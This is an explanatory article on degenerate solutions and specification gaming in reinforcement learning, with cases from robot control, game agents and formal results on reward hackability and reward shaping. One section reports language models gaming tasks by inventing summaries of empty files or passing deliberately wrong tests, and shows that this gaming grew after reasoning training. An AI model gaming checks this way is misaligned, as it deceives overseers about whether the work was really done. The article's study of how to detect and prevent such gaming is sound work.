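# Degenerate solutions in reinforcement-learning optimisation: why they appear in physical control and how to filter them

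## What a degenerate solution is

In reinforcement learning, and in automated search more generally, a degenerate solution is one that earns a high score without achieving what its designer wanted the score to measure. In an early case from computer graphics, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures in 1994 in a simulated world with gravity and friction. Each creature had a body of jointed blocks and a small neural network that drove the joints. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018), which Sims co-authored, describes his first attempts to evolve movement on land. He scored each creature on its average ground velocity over ten simulated seconds, hoping for limbs that push or a snake-like motion. The highest-scoring creatures were tall and rigid, and they fell over. Some turned the fall into a somersault and got a little further.

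Falling raised the score because a rigid column that tips over about its foot moves its midpoint sideways by half its height, whatever its controller does. A taller column therefore covers more ground in the ten seconds, without coordinating any limbs. Sims closed the loophole by running the simulation without muscle forces or friction until the creature's centre of mass had sunk as low as it would go, and only then starting to score it. By that point, a tall body had no height left to convert into speed.

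Every search of this kind has the same parts, which Sims's creatures illustrate. The *policy* is the rule that maps a controller's observations to its actions. For Sims, it was the network that turned signals from the limbs into torques at the joints. A *rollout* is one execution of a policy from start to finish, which for Sims lasted ten seconds. The *reward*, called *fitness* in evolutionary search, is the number a rollout receives. A *candidate* is anything the search proposes and scores. In most robotics that means a policy, but Sims let the body vary as well, so each of his candidates was a whole creature. The *intended outcome* is what the designer wants to happen in the world, whether or not anyone has written it down. Sims wanted a creature that propels itself. The *proxy* is the computable quantity used in place of the intended outcome, which for Sims was ground velocity.

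### How the search works

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, begin from a version so plain that the whole loop fits into five steps:

1. Start with a policy whose behaviour depends on a list of numbers, $\theta$.
2. Draw $N$ random directions $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_N$ and make two slightly altered policies for each, one at $\theta + \nu\delta_k$ and one at $\theta - \nu\delta_k$, where $\nu$ sets the size of the alteration.
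3. Run one rollout with each of the $2N$ policies and add up its reward, $r$.
4. Move $\theta$ towards the alterations that earned more:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left[r(\theta+\nu\delta_k) - r(\theta-\nu\delta_k)\right]\delta_k$$

5. Go back to step 2.

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. With three refinements, this method trained a simulated humanoid to average rewards above 11,500, the highest in the literature at the time. More elaborate algorithms also learn from records of states, actions and rewards, but they differ in how much they extract from each rollout and in what they randomise. Many vary the actions during a rollout instead of the policy's parameters. The task enters the formula above only through $r$, so the update has no separate term for how the designer thinks the robot ought to walk.

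Evolutionary search does not use the formula. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) describes the cycle. The program tests each creature in a population at its task and keeps the most successful. It then copies, combines and randomly mutates their "genes", the coded instructions for growing a creature, to make offspring for the next population, and the testing starts again. Sims typically kept the best fifth of 300 creatures and ran 50 to 100 generations. The program does not analyse why a survivor did well, so if a toppling creature and a crawling one reach the same velocity, they produce equal numbers of offspring.

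Both procedures keep what scores well and produce more like it. People use them because what scores well is often what the designer wanted.

### The definition and its look-alikes

A degenerate solution is a candidate that scores well on the proxy without achieving the intended outcome. The behaviour that earns the score, such as falling over, is the *exploit*. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses "degenerate solution" in much the same sense, for something that satisfies a loosely written specification more easily than doing the real task would.

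The computer already has the number needed to check the first half of the definition. Checking the second half requires someone to look at the behaviour, or a separate test of the outcome. Several other search results, good and bad, look similar to a degenerate solution on a screen but call for different responses.

When a policy simply fails, its low score shows the failure. *Learning to Locomote*, a 2020 study of how the design of the training environment affects walking robots in simulation, gives an example. The study varied the survival bonus, a constant reward that a two-legged walker collects at every step as long as it has not fallen. With the bonus at zero, a basic walking gait was too hard for the training algorithm to discover, and the score was low.

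A lucky score results from noise. Mania and colleagues point out that each reward in their update comes from a noisy evaluation, so a step can go towards the worse of two directions. Repeating the rollouts exposes this kind of luck, but a degenerate solution, such as a tower that scores well by falling, will score well again.

Standing still is harder to classify. In the standard simulated humanoid task that Mania and colleagues used, the survival bonus is 5 per time step, and a rollout lasts up to 1,000 steps. A humanoid that stands motionless for the whole rollout therefore collects 5,000, minus a small penalty for the effort of staying upright. Their search found policies that made the simulated robots stand still for a thousand steps, and they suspected these were local optima, meaning policies that no small change improves. Early attempts to walk tend to end in a fall, which ends the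 bonus, so a policy that is starting to learn to walk scores lower than one that stands still.

Whether such a policy is degenerate depends on how much reward it receives. Earlier work had set 2,500 as the target reward on this task, and a motionless humanoid gets at least twice that. Another group had used 5,280. Mania and colleagues thought neither threshold meaningful for locomotion, because a humanoid that stands and then falls forward at the very end gets more than 5,000. They set their own threshold at 6,000 and subtracted the bonus during training. The standing humanoid is a degenerate solution if the threshold is 2,500 but a failure if it is 6,000, and it would get roughly zero if the reward were for forward speed alone. *Learning to Locomote* reports the same effect after the bonus was raised from its default of 1 to 5, when the walker balanced and never stepped forward. The experimenters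 could tell because they tested every policy on a reward without the bonus.

Some unexpected solutions do achieve the intended outcome. Lehman and colleagues describe a six-legged robot that Cully and co-workers wanted to give many gaits, so that it could still walk after losing a leg or a motor. Their algorithm searched in simulation for the fastest gait at every combination of how much each foot touched the ground. The team assumed that no gait would be possible without any feet touching the ground, but the search found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. In another experiment, a change to the simulator had accidentally disabled the main motor of a robot arm. The arm still reached its targets, though in a poor way that revealed the bug. It turned its elbow slowly away and whipped it back, and inertia swung the whole robot round.

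The line between this last group and degenerate solutions is not firm. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) is a sequel to the 2018 collection, and Lehman and Clune co-wrote both. It describes an experiment in which Batra and co-workers removed the rule that ends a rollout when a simulated humanoid's torso drops too low. The humanoid fell over and learned to move along on its hips, with its feet hardly touching the ground. The 2026 collection calls this an "exploit" and likens it to the six-legged robot on its back, which the 2018 collection had classed as a valid solution.

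Either label can be correct, depending on what the experimenters wanted. Batra's team was collecting diverse gaits, so a gait that doesn't use the feet was valuable to them. Someone who wanted a humanoid to walk upright would reject it. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that unexpected solutions lie on a spectrum, with no objective way to separate the desirable from the undesirable. Anyone running a search therefore needs to write down the intended outcome beforehand, or the decision is left to whoever watches the video. The description should include details that seem too obvious to mention, such as whether the feet must touch the ground.

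Their example of the desirable end is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move was so unconventional that some players thought the operator had made an error. Nobody now disputes that it was a good move, because Go has an exact criterion: winning is both the reward and what the designers wanted. Robot designers seldom have such an exact criterion.

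### The boat race

The best-known degenerate solution comes from a video game rather than a robot. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent (a policy together with the learning algorithm that trains it) playing CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people understand the aim as finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing.

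The trained agent steered into an isolated lagoon and circled, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It did not need to finish the race to score well. Although the boat repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players. The scores alone would have suggested that it raced better than humans.

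Dharna and colleagues conclude from this case that reading the reward function alone would not have revealed the problem. Awarding points for targets along a route is a sensible way to reward following it, provided that the targets do not reappear. If the game's designers had placed the targets a little differently, or left out the lagoon, the same reward might well have produced a boat that raced.

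Most of what people know about degenerate solutions comes from stories like these. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) notes that the catalogues are largely observational, meaning that someone trains a system and then finds the shortcut. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, and the sequel adds 26. Such collections show that degenerate solutions occur under many algorithms and in many tasks, but they can't show how often, because people don't submit the searches that went as planned.

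### The established names

Several older terms overlap with "degenerate solution", and people use them loosely. Krakovna and colleagues define *specification gaming* as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They count the choice of training environment as part of the specification, along with the reward, so the term also covers exploits of simulator bugs. A degenerate solution is what a search returns when specification gaming has occurred.

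Many writers, including Dharna and colleagues, use *reward hacking* as a synonym for specification gaming. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) does too, but then lists specification gaming as one of six categories of reward hacking. Skalse and co-workers gave the term a formal sense in 2022. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises it, a reward function is hackable when optimising it can decrease the true reward. Hackability in this sense is a relation between two reward functions and can exist before any search has run, whereas a degenerate solution is one particular candidate.

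The fault in the reward itself is called *reward misspecification*. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines it as a proxy's failure to rank the possible results in the same order as the true objective. Sims would have ranked a slow crawler above a fast-falling tower, but the tower scored higher on ground velocity.

*Model exploitation* is a narrower term for cases where the search runs inside a model of the world that a neural network has learned from data, and the winning policy gets its score in situations where that model is wrong.

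*Goodhart's law* is the broadest of these terms and comes from outside machine learning. It is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant divided it into four variants. According to *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), these separate harmless drift of a proxy from optimisation that exploits the gap between the proxy and the goal. The law also covers the lucky score, because choosing the highest of many noisy scores partly selects for noise, though few people would call that a hack.

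### Where the gap can lie

An exploit depends on a *gap* between some part of the set-up and what that part represents. In physical control, gaps can occur in three places.

- **The reward** may count something other than the intended outcome, as ground velocity did for Sims.
- **The simulator or learned model** may get the physics wrong, as when other creatures of Sims's swam and jumped by means of errors in his physics code.
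- **The measurement** may misreport what happened, as when a simulated robot hand hovered between the camera and an object and the people judging the video clips took this for a grasp.

Dharna and colleagues use two classes, flawed rewards and flawed environments. They place the robot hand among the flawed rewards but admit that the boundary is fuzzy. For physical systems, flawed measurements deserve a separate class because they need a different repair. The researchers who trained the robot hand had asked their judges a good question, and they fixed the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to estimate.

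## Why a search turns them up

A search returns a degenerate solution when it finds a policy that scores well without doing the task. Mathematically, almost any imperfect reward allows such policies, at least in a weak sense. The chance of finding one depends mostly on how rare they are, how well competing policies score and how many candidates the search tries.

### When two rewards disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$, which is the total reward it collects in an average rollout, usually with later rewards counting for less. Let $J_1$ be the expected return under one reward and $J_2$ under another. The two rewards are *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

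$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

In other words, the two rewards rank some pair of policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, in opposite orders. If $J_1$ is the proxy and $J_2$ measures what the designer wants, then moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ increases $J_1$ but decreases $J_2$.

Their example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the designer. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, but the designer would score them 1 and 2. The pair of reward functions is hackable because they rank these outcomes in opposite orders. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, it still ignores the kitchen, but it never reverses the designer's ranking of two sets of rooms. Whenever this proxy prefers one set, that set leads by at least one point,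 and the kitchen can add only one point to the other set, so the designer would never prefer the other set.

So a reward can leave something out and still be safe, but a small change in what the designer values can make it unsafe. Suppose instead that the designer values the rooms at 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy counts clean rooms. That is safe too. If the kitchen's value rises from 2 to 3, the proxy is no longer safe, because it gives a higher score to cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) than to cleaning the kitchen alone.

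All of this assumes that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. The proxy that ignores only the kitchen is safe under that assumption, but it becomes hackable if the robot can clean a room on some days and not others. For example, one policy cleans only the attic, every day, while another cleans the attic nine days in ten and the kitchen every day. The first scores 1 under both the proxy and the designer's reward. The second scores 0.9 under the proxy but 1.9 under the designer's reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

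Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. A reward is *trivial* on a set of policies if it gives them all the same expected return, and two rewards are *equivalent* if they rank all the policies in the same order. On any policy set that contains an open subset, any two non-trivial rewards that are not equivalent are hackable. An open subset is, roughly, a policy together with all policies whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. Looking only at policies that score close to the maximum, or only at nearly deterministic ones, doesn't avoid the problem, because those sets also contain open subsets.

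The result for finite sets of policies is more encouraging. Skalse and colleagues showed that, for every reward, such a set allows at least one other non-trivial reward that is unhackable with respect to it and not equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this guarantee by adding a condition on the policies' *visit counts*, which record how often each policy is expected to take each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. If each policy's counts are treated as the coordinates of a point, the points must not all lie on one line.

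With two policies, whose counts always lie on a line, a second reward can only rank them the same way as the first, which makes it equivalent, rank them the opposite way, which makes the pair of rewards hackable, or tie them, which makes it trivial. With three policies whose counts do not lie on one line, a second reward can tie two of them and keep the third's place in the ranking.

Even the corrected guarantee establishes only that some safe proxy exists, so the one a designer has written may be unsafe. For example, the all-or-nothing cleaning robot has only eight policies, but a proxy that rewards it for cleaning the attic alone is still hackable.

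### How a small step produces an inversion

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also proves a more general theorem about any two value functions for policies. It defines a *value inversion* as a case where the two functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If the functions are neither trivial nor equivalent, any policy set with an open subset contains an inversion. The functions may disagree because of the reward or because of a wrong model of the physics, so the theorem applies to model exploitation as well.

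The main idea of the proof is simple enough to follow on the robot. Treat a policy as a point whose coordinates are its action probabilities. Suppose that at some point $\pi$ there is a direction $v$ in which $J_1$ rises and $J_2$ falls. Take a small step of size $\varepsilon$ forwards along $v$ and an equal step backwards. Writing $\nabla_v J$ for the slope of $J$ in that direction,

$$J_1(\pi+\varepsilon v)-J_1(\pi-\varepsilon v)\approx 2\varepsilon\,\nabla_v J_1(\pi)>0,$$

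$$J_2(\pi+\varepsilon v)-J_2(\pi-\varepsilon v)\approx 2\varepsilon\,\nabla_v J_2(\pi)<0.$$

The error in these approximations shrinks faster than $\varepsilon$, so a small enough step preserves both signs, and its two end points form an inverted pair. Both end points must also belong to the set, which is why the set has to contain an open subset.

Such a direction is missing only where both functions rise most steeply in the same direction, or where one of them is flat. The harder half of the proof covers the case where their directions of steepest rise match throughout a small region. Expected return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, so if the directions match throughout a small region, they match everywhere. The two functions must then rank all policies alike, which the theorem has ruled out.

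In the robot example, the proxy again leaves out the kitchen, and the starting policy cleans each room on half of all days. The change to try is to clean the attic slightly less and increase kitchen cleaning by twice that amount.

| Policy | Attic | Bedroom | Kitchen | Proxy | Designer's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Step forwards | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 1.51 |
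| Step backwards | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 1.01 | 1.49 |

The backward step scores higher on the proxy, while the designer prefers the forward one, but the difference is 0.02 of a room per day, so the designer would hardly care. The theorem treats this case and the boat circling in its lagoon alike, because it depends only on how the options are ranked and not on the size of the difference between them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* concedes that small, rare inversions are unlikely to matter for safety, and derives a "safe horizon", a planning length within which inversions caused by a wrong model stay below a chosen size.

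The theorems also don't show whether training would ever find the inverted pair. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and they think their own definition may be too strict. It includes policies that do wonderful things but have a low proxy score, which a search for high scores is unlikely to find. For example, they say, an agent learning to wash dishes will not solve climate change along the way. They suggest that later work should weight each inversion by the chance that training encounters it. Both papers also assume finitely many states and actions, whereas joint angles and torques vary continuously, so for a robot the theorems provide a strong hint rather than a proof.

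They make it look pointless to seek a slightly wrong reward that can never mislead a flexible controller, but I would not read them as a reason to despair about rewards.

 

### How selection magnifies a rare exploit

The simplest search of all draws $N$ candidates at random and keeps the one with the highest score, a procedure called *best-of-N*. Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 is an exploit and that exploits outscore every honest candidate. The winner is honest only if all $N$ draws are honest, so

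$$P(\text{winner is an exploit}) = 1 - 0.999^N.$$

The chance of at least one exploit is about 10% with 100 candidates, 50% with 693 and about 87% with 2,048. Someone who watched 20 candidates picked at random would have a 2% chance of seeing an exploit, and might reasonably conclude that the set-up was sound.

The calculation assumes that exploits always win, but in practice the scores often overlap. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses right and wrong answers to problems with checkable solutions. Suppose the scores of right answers follow a bell curve with mean $\mu_c$ and spread $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers one with mean $\mu_w$ and spread $\sigma_w$. If right answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, a larger $N$ first improves the result and later spoils it. The best wrong answer catches up with the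 best right one at roughly

$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

If the spread is 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, the crossover comes at about 7 candidates when right answers lead by one point on average, and at about 3,000 when they lead by two. The formula is approximate, but it shows how a trial with 100 candidates can look fine before a full search with 10,000 goes wrong.

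*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) simulates a search in which a rare class of unsafe candidates passes a safety check and sometimes scores far too high. With one draw, 2.3% of the selected candidates were unsafe. With 8,192 draws, 99.96% were unsafe, and the average true reward had fallen from about 0.79 to 0.20. Choosing at random among the candidates that passed the check left the unsafe share near its starting level, so selection by score caused the increase. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the same drift in models that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions. As the number of draws grew, selection increasingly favoured candidates whose predicted scores were too high.

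*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-N can return only what the base policy, which supplies the candidates, already produces. If an exploit turns up once in a million draws, 2,048 draws have about a 0.2% chance of including it.

Training and evolution weaken this limit because they repeat the selection, starting each round from the last round's winners. Suppose one of Sims's 300 creatures topples, toppling beats everything else, and the surviving fifth have equal numbers of offspring that inherit their behaviour. After one generation there are 5 topplers, after two there are 25, after three there are 125, and after four every creature topples. Mutation would slow this down by breaking some of the copies, but it would also make some better at toppling. The search can therefore find exploits that would almost never appear in the first generation.

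An exploit can spread without outscoring the intended solution. According to Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) in *CriticHack*, an outcome becomes more frequent when it outscores the rollouts it competes with, and early in training most of those are failures. But an exploit that only ties with success cannot displace it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied language models trained on programming tasks whose tests accepted some wrong programs. A wrong program that passed earned the same reward as a correct one, so where both occurred together the update could not distinguish them. The errors were present before training, and the study detected no growth in them as training went on. The paper summarises this as "selected, not taught", based on an exploratory analysis and only for the length of training it measured.

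### Why the exploit is often easier to find

The one-in-1,000 figure above was an assumption, and real exploits can be much more common than the intended skill. Lehman and colleagues observe that exploiting a loophole is often "functionally simpler" for evolution than achieving the desired outcome. Besides the creatures that fell instead of walking, they describe creatures that fell and turned upside down instead of jumping.

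Any extra height helps a creature that scores by falling, so a mutation that lengthens a block improves the score in the same generation. Walking needs several joints to move in the right order, and a half-learned walk may score worse than no walk at all, as it did for the humanoid that stood still. A search that follows small improvements will therefore tend towards solutions whose first steps already raise the score.

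Sometimes agents reach the intended outcome so rarely that they learn nothing from a reward for success alone. Dharna and colleagues give the example of NetHack, a dungeon game whose aim is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface. Researchers therefore usually train NetHack agents on the game score, which also counts killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters there. The difficulty of the real goal led researchers to use the score, and it also made the exploit easier to reach than the goal.

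A reward for exploration can fail in this way too. In an account included by Dharna and colleagues, Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red and rewarded it for screens unlike any it had seen before. The agent quickly left the first room, then stayed in a part of the starting town with animated water, flowers and people walking about. Random combinations of these movements kept producing new screens, which took much less effort than travelling to the next town. Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

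### What happens as the search gets stronger

The classic experiments suggest that better optimisers exploit flawed rewards more, which would be surprising if exploits were always the easy option. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed proxy rewards across four simulated tasks: steering automated cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, dosing insulin, and flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies gave the right quantities the wrong weights, some substituted a different quantity, and some measured only part of the road. They trained policies on each proxy, scored them on the true reward, and varied the size of the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

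| Task | Proxies | True reward fell | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Epidemic | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Insulin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The clearest abrupt case involves cars joining a motorway from a slip road. The true reward favoured a short average commute, while the proxy favoured a high average speed. Smaller networks let the automated car merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped it on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the motorway no longer had to slow down, but the stopped car made the average commute much longer. The change would have been hard to predict from the smaller networks' results.

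Pan and colleagues also found that longer training in Riverraid, where the table shows no harm, eventually lowered the true reward when the proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement. Both rewards had risen at first. In traffic, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward and left the proxy about level. In the epidemic, more testing gave the policy better information but slightly lowered the true reward. In most of the tasks, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated across rollouts, but this did not prevent the harm.

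The researchers designed these nine rewards to be flawed, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary rewards fail. The insulin case is also a debatable failure. Larger networks reduced the patient's health risk further, which the proxy rewarded, but used more insulin, and this counts as a failure only because the researchers chose the cost of treatment as the true reward. With one Riverraid proxy, which rewarded the plane for surviving with as little shooting as possible, larger networks generally flew better and scored more points in the game, although some agents found a bug that kept the plane parked at the start.

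The merging car also shows that not all exploits are easy to find. Stopping a car takes no skill, so the smaller networks presumably couldn't tell when stopping would increase the reward. A weak search can find some exploits, but others appear only when the search improves. If a reward produces no exploits with a small network, a larger one may still find some.

More recent evidence comes from language models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users would not want. In one, a file that should contain an article to summarise is empty, and the scoring code checks only that every answer is present and has the right format. A model games the task if it invents a summary. In another, one of the tests for a programming problem expects a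 wrong output, and a model games the task if it passes that test.

The evidence on optimisation pressure comes from four pairs of models, each comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning meant to improve its reasoning. The rate of gaming rose in all four pairs, by between 32% and 170% relative to the earlier model. In the pair with the 32% rise, the earlier model had already learned from the written reasoning of other models trained to reason. Without that pair, the smallest rise was 56%. The increase averaged 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, which is consistent with the heavy use of coding problems in training. Letting a trained model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models tested gamed more at high effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them, and each model gamed less at high effort in at least one setting.

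Part of the rise may be due to greater competence, since some of the earlier models made too little progress on the harder tasks to game them. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also had no access to the leading commercial models' training data, so they could not tell how much of the gaming carried over from exploits rewarded in training and how much came from the general style of reasoning that such training produces. The comparison with robot training is indirect, because these models were gaming tasks they had not been trained on, whereas a robot's policy usually exploits the reward it was trained on.

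## Finding gaps in the reward of a physical task

A control reward is usually a weighted sum of terms,

$$r_t = \sum_i w_i\, r_i(s_t, a_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the robot and its surroundings at time step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and $w_i$ is the weight of term $i$. One term might reward forward speed, for example, while another subtracts the effort of the motors. To look for gaps, take the terms one at a time, ignore what each is for, and list the ways a body could earn it. Then look at the sum, because a behaviour that loses a little on one term may gain more on another.

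A reward is worth checking for gaps again after every repair, as a story in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) shows. A researcher wanted a simulated robot hand to pick up a hammer and drive in a nail, and rewarded it for how far the nail went in. The hand punched the nail in without the hammer. The researcher then added a reward term for picking up the hammer, and the hand picked it up and threw it at the nail. Irpan heard the story second-hand and had not seen a video, but found it plausible.

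Strange behaviour can come from a gap in the reward or from a search that is stuck on a poor solution. Irpan thought the second was much more common. An engineer can tell the two apart by estimating how much reward the intended behaviour would earn. If it would earn more than the strange behaviour, the search is stuck, as it was with the humanoid that stood still. If it would earn less, the reward has a gap.

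### Progress that pays more than once

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance on a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, a Danish magazine article by Randløv (1998), describes an agent that could turn the handlebars and shift its weight. It fell about 500 times before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

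To guide a bicycle-riding agent to a goal, one reward function gave it points for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It approached the distant goal for about half of each lap and moved away for the other half. If each metre of approach earns one point and the goal is a kilometre away, riding to the goal earns 1,000 points. A lap with a radius of 20 metres includes 40 metres of approach, so the agent earns the same amount in 25 laps and can earn more by continuing to circle.

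Rewards for steps on the way to a goal are called *shaping rewards*. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to add them without creating this kind of loop. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen's 2016 lecture slides on their proof, gives the example of a bicycle on a line of four positions with the goal at the end. Each move loses 1 point, and the final move into the goal earns 100. If every forward move also earns a bonus of 3, the bicycle can gain points by going back and forth.

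| Move | No shaping | Bonus for forward moves | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Forward, then back | −2 | +1 | −2 |

With the bonus, an agent that goes back and forth 200 times before entering the goal earns 200 points more than one that goes straight there. The last column removes the profit by taking back on every backward move what the forward move gave. To do this in general, the designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, and adds to each move from $s$ to $s'$ the reward

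$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. In the table $\gamma$ is 1, and the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9.

Over a rollout of $T$ steps, the shaping rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

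Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last potentials remain. Without discounting, a loop that returns to its starting state earns exactly zero. With discounting, a single loop can leave a remainder, but the rest of the rollout cancels it. In a rollout that never ends, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero if the potentials are bounded, so every policy receives the same total, $-\Phi(s_0)$.

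Adding the same constant to every policy's return cannot change how the policies rank. Skalse and colleagues would call the shaped and unshaped rewards equivalent, which exempts them from the theorem that almost any other pair of rewards is hackable. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal, which matters because training seldom reaches the optimum.

If a bicycle falls over just short of the goal and the potential $\Phi$ is high there, the agent keeps the shaping reward it collected on the way. Setting the potential to zero whenever a rollout ends, whether in a fall or a success, cancels that reward. The potential must also depend only on the state, so if a robot has to complete several subgoals in order, the state needs to record which ones it has completed. Otherwise, the robot could be rewarded for the same progress again.

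Potential-based shaping does not fix a wrong underlying reward. In the boat race, the reward was the game's score. If a potential were added to it, circling in the lagoon would still earn more than racing, by the same margin. The designer would have to remove the points for targets, reward finishing, and use a potential only to guide the boat along the course.

Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial value estimates come from the potential. The potential is in effect a first guess at how good each state is, so a good one speeds up learning and a bad one can slow it down.

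### The wrong quantity measured

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. The arm learned nothing when only the finished stack was rewarded, because random movements almost never produced one. They added smaller rewards for earlier stages. At each time step, the arm received 0.125 when its fingers were around the first brick, 0.25 when that brick was at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 when the bricks were stacked.

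They say the 3 cm condition can be met only if the arm is holding the brick. That is true if the whole brick has to be 3 cm up, but in one version the grasping reward used the wrong reference point, and the arm flipped the brick over. Krakovna and colleagues identify the point as the bottom face, which rests on the table when the brick is upright. Flipping the brick puts that face on top, so the arm doesn't have to grasp or lift the brick.

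The reward was a fixed bonus for raising the face past 3 cm, though the case is often retold as if the reward rose with the height of the face. A reader of the article by Krakovna and colleagues, which DeepMind first published on its blog, asked why the arm had not put the brick upside down on the other one, since that would have raised the face further. Krakovna replied that the bonus was fixed. The flip already earned all of it, so the harder manoeuvre would have added nothing. Checking any threshold reward for gaps should therefore include looking for the easiest way to cross the threshold.

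Measuring the height of the red brick's centre would help, because flipping the brick hardly changes that height. Krakovna and colleagues also suggest that a stack should count as finished only if the red brick's top face is above its bottom face and the bottom face lines up with the top of the blue brick.

The stacking condition published by Popov and colleagues compares a point near the centre of the first brick with a point just above the second, and requires them to be close along each of three axes. An arm that holds the brick in the right place without letting go would satisfy this condition, and an upside-down brick might too if the tolerances are loose enough. If the brick has to stay in place after the arm leaves, the condition should also require the fingers to be clear of it.

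The axes are fixed to the second brick rather than to the room because that brick can move. This suits stacking, but a moving frame of reference can also create a gap in the reward. Irpan repeats another second-hand account, in which a simulated arm had to reach a point above a table. The designer had defined the point relative to the table but had not fixed the table to the floor. The arm hit the table hard and knocked it over, and the point landed next to the end of the arm.

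Reward terms can also leave a gap where one ends and the next begins. In another failure that Popov and colleagues report, the arm held on to the brick and never stacked it, because it would have lost the grasping reward before it started to earn the stacking reward. A designer can find such a dip by writing down the total reward at each stage of the intended motion and checking whether it ever falls. In their final version, the reward is at most 0.125 while the hand approaches, between 0.25 and 0.5 while the arm carries the brick to the stacking point, and 1 once the bricks are stacked.

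Another option is to use fewer reward terms, so that there are fewer to check. In one stacking experiment, rollouts started at random points along the path of a controller that could already do the task, and the reward for a finished stack was then enough on its own. Every training run learned to stack within a million time steps. This method needs a working controller or a human demonstrator to supply the starting points.

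### Terms that are flat near their target

A reward term can measure the right quantity and still have little effect where accuracy matters most. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) gives an example from a simulated humanoid 1.91 metres tall and weighing 69 kg. The policy controlled ten leg joints and one waist joint. Bora trained it in four stages with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which took about 14 hours on one laptop.

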